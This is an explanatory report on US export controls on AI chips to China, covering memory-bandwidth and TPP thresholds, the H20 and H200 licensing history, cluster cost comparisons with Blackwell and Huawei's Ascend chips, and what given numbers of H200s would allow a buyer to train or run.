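The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, targeting Chinese chipmakers rather than the H20. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a faster processor needs faster memory to run at its full speed. China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow their production.

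The rules measure high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by its memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack needs a license if its density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Each of the H200's six stacks delivers about 800 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, a density of about 6.7, which is more than three times the limit. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

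BIS divided bandwidth by area for the same reason as in 2023. If it had limited only the bandwidth of each stack, a chip designer could have used more stacks of a smaller type at little extra cost.

An exception allows American and allied companies to send slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, to a plant that packages it with a processor, even if the plant is in China. The finished product must generally be below the limits for AI chips. If the supplier gets the finished chips back from the plant, it must count the stacks in them and investigate any gap of more than 1% between that count and the number it sent. If it cannot explain the gap, it must report it to BIS.

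The control applies only to memory that a company ships separately. Once a manufacturer packages HBM with a processor, the limits for AI chips apply instead, and those limits did not cover memory. A Chinese company needed a license to import separate HBM for its own chip but could still import an H20 with very fast HBM already inside. BIS reasoned that the existing chip controls were enough for the finished product. They were enough for the H100 but not for the H20.

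### April 2025: a license for the H20

The government closed that gap four months later, without publishing a new threshold. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo required a license. According to an Nvidia filing, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

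The H20 restriction was the first US restriction on finished AI chips because of their memory. It also brought back link speed as a criterion, which BIS had dropped 18 months earlier. The only limits in the filing are the H20's specifications, about 4,000 gigabytes per second for memory and 900 gigabytes per second for links. The filing does not explain how officials would judge a "combination" of the two, so a designer could not work out exactly how slow a new chip had to be. Fortune (2025) reports that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

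Nvidia did not produce another version of the H100 for China. According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," referring to the chip family that includes the H100 and H20. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. BIS approved sales that August, so the license requirement did not amount to a permanent ban.

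### January 2026: a ceiling on speed and memory

The January 2026 rule added two published limits for China and Macau. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must also meet conditions on supply, buyers and testing.

The 2026 ceilings determine only which standard officials use to review a license application. The 2023 thresholds determine whether a chip needs a license, so a chip with a TPP of 15,000 still needs one.

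The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 is at about three-quarters of both ceilings. The MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,800 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS does not explain how it chose the ceilings, but it appears to have set them just high enough to admit the AMD chip.

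The new ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the earlier 4,800 threshold and almost nine times the H20's score. It still excludes the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. The Institute for Progress calculates that the B30A would be at more than 18 times the control threshold and the H200 at almost ten times. Both figures appear to use the lowest threshold of 1,600, which would put the B30A's TPP at about 30,000. The H200 is at 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

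BIS counts the bandwidth of memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and a company may leave out only memory traffic it has already counted as link speed. A designer therefore cannot get under the bandwidth ceiling by moving memory to another part of the machine. BIS sets no ceiling on link speed, but the seller must report it, along with memory capacity and power use, and BIS can consider it when judging the application.

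The rule also prevents Nvidia from designing new chips for China to fall just under the limit, as it did with the H20, a practice that had undermined the 2022 and 2023 limits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that a chip can qualify only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip designed for China with a TPP of 20,999 would therefore not qualify.

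### What a limit on each chip leaves out

A per-chip limit does not restrict how many chips are sold, and for inference, buying many H20s can more than make up for their slow arithmetic. Seven H20s can do slightly more arithmetic per second than one H100, and together they have more than eight times its memory bandwidth.

The limits also don't account for price. The Institute for Progress points out that the B30A would deliver half the performance of Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, the B300, at half the price. The B30A counts as half as good under a TPP limit, but a company with a fixed budget and enough room in its data center could buy twice as many and get nearly the same total performance.

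Software makes a large difference too, because TPP is a theoretical peak that no real program reaches. The MI325X has a TPP about 31% higher than the H200's. But if a developer's software kept the H200 busy 40% of the time and the MI325X only 30%, the H200 would do slightly more work. Better software can also raise the useful output of chips a country already has, and export limits on hardware don't account for that gain.

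TPP also misses much of the benefit of smaller number formats. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half the size gets the same score. This compares circuitry fairly, but developers care about how fast a model runs. Unlike the A100, the H100 can do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is precise enough for much AI training. The H100's TPP is 3.2 times the A100's, but a developer who moves from 16-bit training on an A100 to 8-bit training on an H100 gets up to 6.3 times as many operations per second. Nvidia's newer chips extend the same advantage to 4-bit numbers.

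## How much does it matter that a chip is a generation old?

An older chip falls behind much faster in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast the specifications and launch prices of Nvidia's data-center chips grew from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years and launch prices every five years.

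At those rates, a chip two years behind the newest one has about 38% of its arithmetic speed and 66% of its memory bandwidth, for roughly three-quarters of the price. A buyer with a fixed budget who is limited to the older chip therefore gets about half as much arithmetic but almost 90% as much memory bandwidth. Since training depends mainly on arithmetic and much inference depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the delay raises the cost of training far more than the cost of much inference.

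The table compares the Nvidia chips in this dispute with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Values in the last three columns are scaled so that the B300 equals 100.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price | 8-bit arithmetic per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar |
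|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 22 | 27 | 230 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 55 | 70 | 110 |
| B30A (never approved for China) | about 30,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 19,200 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The prices are rough. The H200 and B300 prices come from server rental rates, the B30A price from reports of Nvidia's plans, and the H20 price from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Their figures would put the H200 at about 73 rather than 55, which would make it a worse buy than the B300 even for memory. The H20 offers by far the most memory bandwidth per dollar and the least arithmetic.

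### The cost of an equally fast cluster

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates the cost of using older chips by comparing whole clusters that do the same work. It starts with a cluster of B300 servers, each holding eight chips. Using data from the research group Epoch AI on 41 real clusters, it attributes 71% of the cost to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to electricity. It then calculates what each part would cost if the developer used H200s to reach the same 8-bit speed.

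- **Servers:** A B300 server does 36 petaflops (36 × 10^15 operations per second) and an H200 server 16, so the developer needs 2.25 times as many. Each rents for $22.58 an hour instead of $41.24. If purchase prices follow rents, as IFP assumes, this part rises from 71 to about 87.
- **Network:** The cost grows with the number of chips, so it rises from 19 to about 43.
- **Electricity:** An H200 server draws 10.2 kilowatts at most and a B300 server 15.1, so this part rises from 10 to about 15.

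The total is about 145, compared with 100 for the B300 cluster. IFP also counts the extra layers of switches in a larger network, and estimates the premium at around 50%. More than half of that premium comes from connecting the additional chips.

The same arithmetic explains the smaller premium for the B30A, which IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts at about 20%. Two B30As cost the same as one B300 and do the same work, but the developer must connect twice as many chips. If the B300 cluster costs 100, doubling the network cost from 19 to 38 raises the total to 119.

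More chips can make up for the H200's slower arithmetic at a tolerable price, but making up for the H20's would cost far too much. Matching one B300 takes about 15 H20s, and at the same network cost per chip, the network alone would cost almost three times as much as the entire B300 cluster.

IFP expects the Chinese government to pay part of the H200 premium. Its estimate of the premium predates the US government's 25% share of H200 revenue. If Nvidia passed that charge on to buyers in full, the premium could reach about 75%. A premium that high might deter a company buying without a subsidy, but probably not a government that badly wanted the computing power.

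### Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

Nvidia has advertised that its GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, runs inference 30 times faster per chip than the H200. IFP argues that this compares Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst, and adjusts the claim in three steps.

| Step | Divide by | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | | 30 |
| Use 8-bit arithmetic on both chips | 2 | 15 |
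| Give the H200s an equally large fast network | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Compare cost instead of number of chips | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The network step is the most doubtful. Nvidia sells H200s in groups of eight connected by NVLink, its fastest type of link. IFP suggests that Chinese companies might be able to connect larger groups this way, because Nvidia marketed a 256-chip system of the same generation in 2023 and Google joined 16 older A100s in 2020. But the 256-chip system no longer appears to be on sale, and IFP suspects that Nvidia has disabled the feature.

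The price adjustment also seems too favorable to the H200. In IFP's own rental figures, a server of eight B200s (the ordinary Blackwell chip) costs about 1.6 times as much as an H200 server, not 2.5 times. Dividing by 1.6 instead would leave Blackwell with an advantage of about 2.7 times.

Still, most of the thirtyfold gap disappears, and how much remains depends on the job. In Nvidia's tests, the GB200's lead fell from 30 times to five when each user received only four tokens a second. IFP's other two adjustments eliminate the rest. But industry experts told IFP that H200s cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to use as GB200s for large models at normal commercial speeds, if the buyer has only the standard groups of eight. IFP's overall range, from equal cost to five times the cost, covers both cases.

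### Four-bit arithmetic

These estimates date from late 2025 and mostly assume 8-bit arithmetic. The H200 cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, while the B300 multiplies them three times as fast as 8-bit ones. If a developer could train a model entirely in 4 bits, it would need almost seven H200 servers to match one B300 server. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then deliver a fifth as much computing per dollar as a B300 cluster, so the premium for using H200s would rise from 50% to about 400%.

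Training in 4 bits is difficult because the rounding errors are larger and can damage the model. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading model trained this way. Nvidia had published promising results, but on a model with only 12 billion weights.

The H200's lack of 4-bit arithmetic is easier to work around in inference than in training. The chip can store the weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits just before multiplying. It then reads half as much data for each token as it would with 8-bit weights, which gives most of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic when reading from memory is the bottleneck. The arithmetic is no faster, so Blackwell keeps its advantage in processing long prompts.

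Companies now commonly run large models in 4 bits. In July 2026, the DeepSeek V4 Pro results in SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a set of public speed tests, all used 4-bit numbers for the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, published by vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends Nvidia's 4-bit format. This format shrinks the model, leaves room to serve more users together and uses the chip's faster arithmetic. The upper half of IFP's range is therefore probably the better guide for large models today.

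It is harder to tell which number formats the leading American companies use for training, because they rarely disclose them. In 2025, Google and Anthropic relied heavily on chips that could not train in 4 bits. IFP's 50% premium may therefore still be about right for a comparison with Blackwell.

The H200 is now two generations behind Rubin. One Rubin chip does 17.5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, almost nine times as much as an H200. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a token costs about a tenth as much on a Rubin rack as on a GB200 rack. Rubin has only 2.4 times the GB200's memory bandwidth and at most five times its 4-bit speed, so the claim probably also depends on a job that suits the new system unusually well.

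### Where more chips do not make up for worse ones

Some jobs need many chips to work closely together. For example, many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many parts. Operators spread those parts over dozens of chips, so each token triggers a burst of data transfers between chips. If the links are slow, extra chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

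SemiAnalysis measured the effect of networking by comparing chips of the same generation. When running the DeepSeek R1 model at 125 tokens a second per user, each Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack produced up to 4.4 times as much output as one in a group of eight. For that job, the network mattered about as much as a new generation of chips.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 10,000 B300s would have a failure about every four hours. Replacing them would take 22,500 H200s, which would have a failure about every two hours. A failure can stop a large training run and force the developer to go back to the last saved copy of the model. Developers can work around failures, but they lose time.

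A test of AMD's MI355X suggests how much software can affect a chip's performance. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the MI355X is 12% faster on paper than the B300 in 16-bit arithmetic. But in SemiAnalysis's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it produced 64% fewer tokens than the B200, which is older and slower than the B300. A buyer would need nearly three times as many of the AMD chips to match the B200's output.

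### Huawei's CloudMatrix

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the clearest example of a company making up for weaker chips by using more of them. It joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in one system, while Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 Blackwell chips. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, and a Blackwell chip in the GB200 rack has about 40,000. With more than five times as many chips, the Huawei system has about 1.6 times the total TPP of the Nvidia rack and twice the total memory bandwidth.

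IFP calculates that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much processing per watt as CloudMatrix. CloudMatrix therefore uses about four times the electricity to do 1.6 times the arithmetic. That would be a serious problem in many American data centers, which struggle to get enough power. China has several times as much generating capacity as the United States, so electricity probably does not limit Huawei there.

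IFP also considers it misleading to compare one CloudMatrix system with one Nvidia rack, because Nvidia's customers can connect as many racks as they like. The useful comparison is how much computing each country can get for its money and how many chips it can make. Each CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

Huawei plans much larger systems. It has announced the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips, but the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. In systems of this size, the connections between chips use a lot of power. Clubic's *Huawei dévoile ses nouvelles puces IA et accélère son offensive contre NVIDIA* reports Huawei's claim that new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts on connections alone in its planned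 4,096-chip system.

### The best American and Chinese chips

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. It puts the TPP of Nvidia's best chip at about five times that of Huawei's best, and projects a gap of 17 times by the second half of 2027. CFR was arguing against H200 sales, and people now often cite the projection to argue that Huawei is no threat to Nvidia.

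Huawei updated its chip plans in September 2026. The TPP figures below are calculated from the speeds in those plans, except the figure for the 910C, which is based on IFP's comparison of that chip with the H200.

| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 9,600 |
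| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 32,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 140,000–200,000 | 19,200 |

CFR was right that the new 950 would score lower than the 910C. Rubin's highest score is almost exactly 17 times the 910C's, so by this measure the gap already exists. Rubin's lower score, based on the 4-bit speed that Nvidia quotes for training, is about 12 times the 910C's.

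But the forecast for late 2027 now looks too high. CFR expected the first Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of that year, and Huawei has since moved it up to the first quarter. If the 960PR also arrives on time, Rubin will have four to six times its TPP. However, Nvidia now releases a new generation almost every year, so it may well have a faster chip by then. Huawei's figures for 2027 are also only plans.

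TPP understates the 950DT's capabilities. Its memory is 25% faster than the 910C's, its links are more than twice as fast, and it can do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C cannot. CFR acknowledges that its comparison leaves out number formats and real-world performance, but expects that including them would favor the United States.

CFR also suggested that the 950's low score could mean Huawei was struggling to make good chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) offers some support for this. It found that the 950 comes in many versions, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's specification. Huawei pairs the weaker processors with the weaker memory and sells them as lower grades.

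Tests have shown both larger and smaller performance gaps than the specifications suggest. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's TPP, but DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of the H100's performance from it, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. CFR cites this result as evidence about training, although the tests measured inference.

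The 950DT has done better than its specifications. On December 1, 2026 DeepSeek published results from the chips that serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers. Per hour, an Ascend earned about 37% as much as a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* identifies the rival as Nvidia's B200, which has 5.6 times the Ascend's 8-bit speed and twice its memory bandwidth. Reading the values off DeepSeek's charts, TMTPost calculated how the Ascend's output compared as each chip served more users:

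| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT output as a share of the B200's |
|---|---|
| 8 | 93% |
| 32 | 65% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 36% |

With few users, neither chip is heavily loaded, and good software can make the slower one perform almost as well as the faster one. With many users, the faster chip's advantage grows, as with the H20 and the H100. TMTPost infers from the speed of DeepSeek's live service that each chip serves about 64 users, so the 93% figure has little commercial relevance.

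DeepSeek needs two or three Ascends to replace one B200 in this work. Zaobao notes that the company did not publish the chips' cost or energy use, so outsiders can't tell which is cheaper to run. The result also provides little evidence about training. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the Ascend at about a third of Blackwell's speed in processing prompts, and training depends even more on arithmetic than prompt processing does.

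### How long an old chip stays useful

IFP estimates that companies have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. The first Hopper chip, the H100, came out in 2022 and the H200 in 2024, so if that pattern holds, companies would still be training frontier models on Hoppers through 2026, and perhaps on the H200 for longer. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on Hoppers. Companies keep many of their newest clusters secret, so this list probably makes the world's equipment look older than it was.

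Rental prices are more recent evidence. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that customers renewing long-term Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) also reports her statement that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction. Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, but a nearly obsolete chip would hardly rent for more than it did when new.

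The higher rents show that computing power is scarce enough for companies to pay heavily for old chips, but those companies may be using Hoppers for inference or smaller research projects rather than to train leading models. The higher rents also weaken IFP's assumption that rents track purchase prices, since in a shortage the rent for an old chip can rise well above what the chip cost to make.

IFP expects future chip generations to stay at the frontier for less than four years, because Nvidia now replaces them faster. A chip that is no longer good enough to train the best American model can still be the best one a Chinese company can buy. More than two years after Nvidia released it, the H200 still has, on paper, almost twice the TPP of the Ascend 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth.

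## What can a buyer do with a thousand, a hundred thousand or a million chips?

A thousand H200s can run thousands of copies of a strong existing model but are far too few to train a leading one. A hundred thousand could train a model on the scale of the largest known training run of 2025. A million would provide as much computing power as Anthropic or Meta's AI lab used at the end of that year.

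### How much training the chips allow

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

An H200's peak speed is 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips never sustain their peak, so estimates often assume 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. For a thousand H200s, the formula gives:

1,000 × (9.895 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

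A hundred thousand chips would do 3 × 10^26 operations and a million would do 3 × 10^27, if the developer could keep the larger clusters equally busy, which is difficult. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double all these figures.

The table uses the formula in reverse to show how many H200s a developer would need to repeat some well-known training runs in 90 days.

| Model | Training operations | H200s needed, 16-bit | H200s needed, 8-bit |
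|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 500 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.4 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Largest run of 2026 (estimate) | about 1.3 × 10^27 | 420,000 | 210,000 |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The run lasted about two months. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H200. The GPT-4 figure is a rough calculation that uses the count of about 25,000 chips in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, assuming that they were A100s and ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 in the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

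The last row is the least certain, because the leading companies no longer publish these numbers. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. *My picture of the present in AI* gets the same number from the formula, with 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed. Both estimates come from the online forum LessWrong, and the true figure could easily be twice or half as large.

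A buyer with too few chips can train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. A thousand H200s would need about 52 years to complete the largest training run of 2026, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

The number of chips needed to stay at the frontier also rises quickly. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues, a purchase just large enough for a frontier training run this year will supply only a fifth of the compute needed for one next year.

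The table also understates what a developer needs, because it covers only the final training run. Developers use most of their research chips for experiments that help them choose that run. DeepSeek used more than the 2,048 chips in V3's final run to develop the model. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts the cluster behind DeepSeek's later R1 model at 50,000 Hopper chips, of which 30,000 were H20s.

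### How many copies of a model the chips can run

A "copy" here means one conversation or one automated agent at work, producing about 30 tokens a second. That is several times faster than most people read.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured 1,388 tokens per second per chip at that speed. This total includes both the 8,000-token prompts and the 1,000-token answers, so only a ninth of it is output. Each H200 therefore generated about 154 output tokens per second, enough for five copies. With Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model with a trillion weights, SemiAnalysis measured 974 tokens per second, enough for between three and four copies per chip.

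A well-run service can do much better. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* cites DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when about 1,800 H800s generated 168 billion tokens at 20–22 tokens a second per user, or about 50 copies per chip. DeepSeek's users had shorter prompts relative to the answers, and the system reused stored work for more than half of the prompt text. Outsiders have matched this kind of performance. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each server of eight H100s, with 2,000-token prompts.

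Agents that work for hours are much more demanding to run because they build up a long record that the chip must keep reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of Nvidia's Blackwell systems by a factor of 40. If the H200 slowed down as much, running one copy would take eight chips. Storing earlier work would recover some of the lost output.

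A thousand H200s could therefore run about 5,000 copies of a large model in ordinary use, perhaps 50,000 in a service like DeepSeek's, and about 100 in the worst case for agents. A hundred thousand chips could run a hundred times as many.

The largest models may not suit the H200. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, while a server of eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. An operator has to split the model across servers, and the links between servers are slower than those within one. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, each chip in a rack of 72 newer Blackwells produced 169 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user had to receive a fast 107 tokens a second. The gap is probably smaller at lower speeds.

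Copies of a model are hard to compare with people, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's chips, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, could run 7 million "digital workers", or about 15 per H100. It divides the number of tokens the chips could produce in a day by the number a model needs to do a person's daily work. The estimate ranges from 400,000 to 300 million digital workers and covers only tasks that models could already do in 2025.

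### Hacking, intelligence and research

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can already complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A thousand H200s could run more than a hundred attacks at once, even if each agent occupied eight chips. By comparison, the 2025 campaign that used Anthropic's model had about 30 targets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best models with published weights are only six or seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, so the buyer would not need to train a model. A hundred thousand chips would let a government attack far more organizations or search far more software for flaws, though it would also need people to check and use the results.

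Intelligence agencies and police would use the chips mainly to read text. On the day covered by DeepSeek's figures, its chips processed 266 billion tokens of new prompt text, about 150 million per chip, while also generating answers. At that rate, a security service would need about 10,000 chips to run a large model on 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people. It would need about 2,500 at the input speed LMSYS reported, 52,300 tokens per second per server. A smaller model could do the first sorting with even fewer chips.

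Automated research takes the most chips, because the agents need to run experiments as well as write code. Writing the code takes fewer chips than the experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used about a million output tokens each per day. At that rate, a thousand H200s could supply several thousand people. Experiments can use almost any number of chips. With a million H100-equivalents, a lab could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's lab 1 million.

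The table puts these estimates together. The power figures cover only the servers, at their maximum draw.

| H200s | Power | What becomes possible | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Adapt a published model to a special purpose and run hundreds of copies | Hacking of chosen targets |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in three months, or run about 5,000 copies | Hacking of many targets at once; weapons simulation |
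| 10,000 | 13 MW | Repeat GPT-4's final run in under three months, or read some of every Chinese citizen's messages daily | Mass surveillance and intelligence analysis |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Repeat Grok 4's final run in two and a half to five months, or run about 500,000 copies | Military and intelligence use of near-frontier models |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 GW | Exceed the largest run of 2026 several times over, or equip a whole leading lab at its 2025 level | Loss of the American lead; automated AI research |

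Known Chinese projects fall mostly in the first three rows. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* describes a planned center in Xinjiang with more than 8,000 H200s and a county-owned company in Jiangsu that sought 384. The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule equals about 760 H200s, which is near the second row.

A server with eight H200s probably costs more than $300,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting Nvidia AI GPUs he bought*. At that price, a thousand chips would cost about $40 million, which a university or a small city could afford, and a million would cost about $40 billion.

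### Harms that need a minimum number of chips

Some of these dangers appear only when a buyer has enough chips, while others grow with every chip. This difference affects how effective a limit can be.

Training a model with a particular dangerous ability is an example of the first kind. A developer with half the compute needed gets a weaker model, which may be unable to do the dangerous task at all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Running thousands of extra copies of an older model might not have made up that difference.

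Once a developer has trained the model, the developer can copy the weights to any suitable chips, and a later limit on sales cannot take away the model's abilities. To prevent this kind of harm, a limit has to keep the buyer below the computing power needed to train the model.

The harm from surveillance, intelligence analysis and large-scale hacking mostly grows with every chip, so officials can reduce it by allowing fewer chips to be sold, even if they cannot stop the activity. Research only partly follows this pattern. Every chip allows more experiments, but some ideas can only be shown to work in a very large training run.

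The effect of a shipment also depends on how many chips the buyer already has. Another 20,000 H200s would do little for a company with 10,000 that wanted to train a frontier model, but they could be decisive for one with 190,000. Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that if the United States sold China only a few hundred thousand H200s, many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. He thinks sales of several million would be far more dangerous, partly because the advantage compounds as developers with more chips make better products, which bring in more money for research.

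### Concentrated and dispersed chips

CFR considers a hypothetical sale of three million H200s in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally and each put its 750,000 in a single data center, each center would be about three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

The comparison with Colossus is now out of date. By November 2026, the largest known data center was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Hardwareluxx's *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende* reports that it had about 550,000 chips, all Blackwells. A center with 750,000 H200s would have half the capacity of Colossus 2. It would still be about seven times as powerful as Huawei's large center in Horinger, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

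The training runs that 750,000 chips allow depend greatly on who owns them. This table shows how long each owner would need for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit speed.

| How 750,000 H200s are divided | Time for each owner to match the largest run of 2026 |
|---|---|
| One company with 750,000 | 25 days |
| Ten companies with 75,000 each | 8 months |
| 75 companies with 10,000 each | 5 years |

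The middle row resembles an actual policy. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, describes US licenses that let ten Chinese buyers purchase up to 75,000 H200s each. That cap would slow each buyer a great deal, but it would not clearly prevent a frontier-sized run, which would take eight months, just inside the nine-month limit. Each buyer could nearly match the scale of Grok 4's training run in three months.

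Spreading chips among many companies matters much less for inference than for training. Seventy-five companies with 10,000 chips each can run about as many copies of a model in total as one company with 750,000. A government that wanted to analyze intercepted messages could divide the work among all 75 companies, because each message can be analyzed separately.

Owners can also combine chips at different sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Each company controlled its whole run and could arrange fast connections between the sites. Ten rival Chinese companies would have to agree to share their chips, or the government would have to force them to, and the longer connections would slow training somewhat. A limit on how many chips each buyer can have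 therefore makes a very large run slower and harder to organize, but a determined government could probably get around it.

### Do better methods make chip counts matter less?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Critics of chip limits conclude that China can replace chips with ingenuity.

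The usual reply is that efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has 100,000, and a new method doubles what each chip can achieve. Both developers' effective compute doubles, so the first still has ten times as much as the second.

This reply works for the race between countries, but not for harms with a fixed threshold. If methods double in efficiency every year, a dangerous ability that takes 200,000 chips today will take 100,000 next year and 25,000 in three years. The larger developer will have something better by then, but the smaller one will still have acquired the dangerous ability. A chip limit delays this, which is useful if defenders use the time to fix their software.

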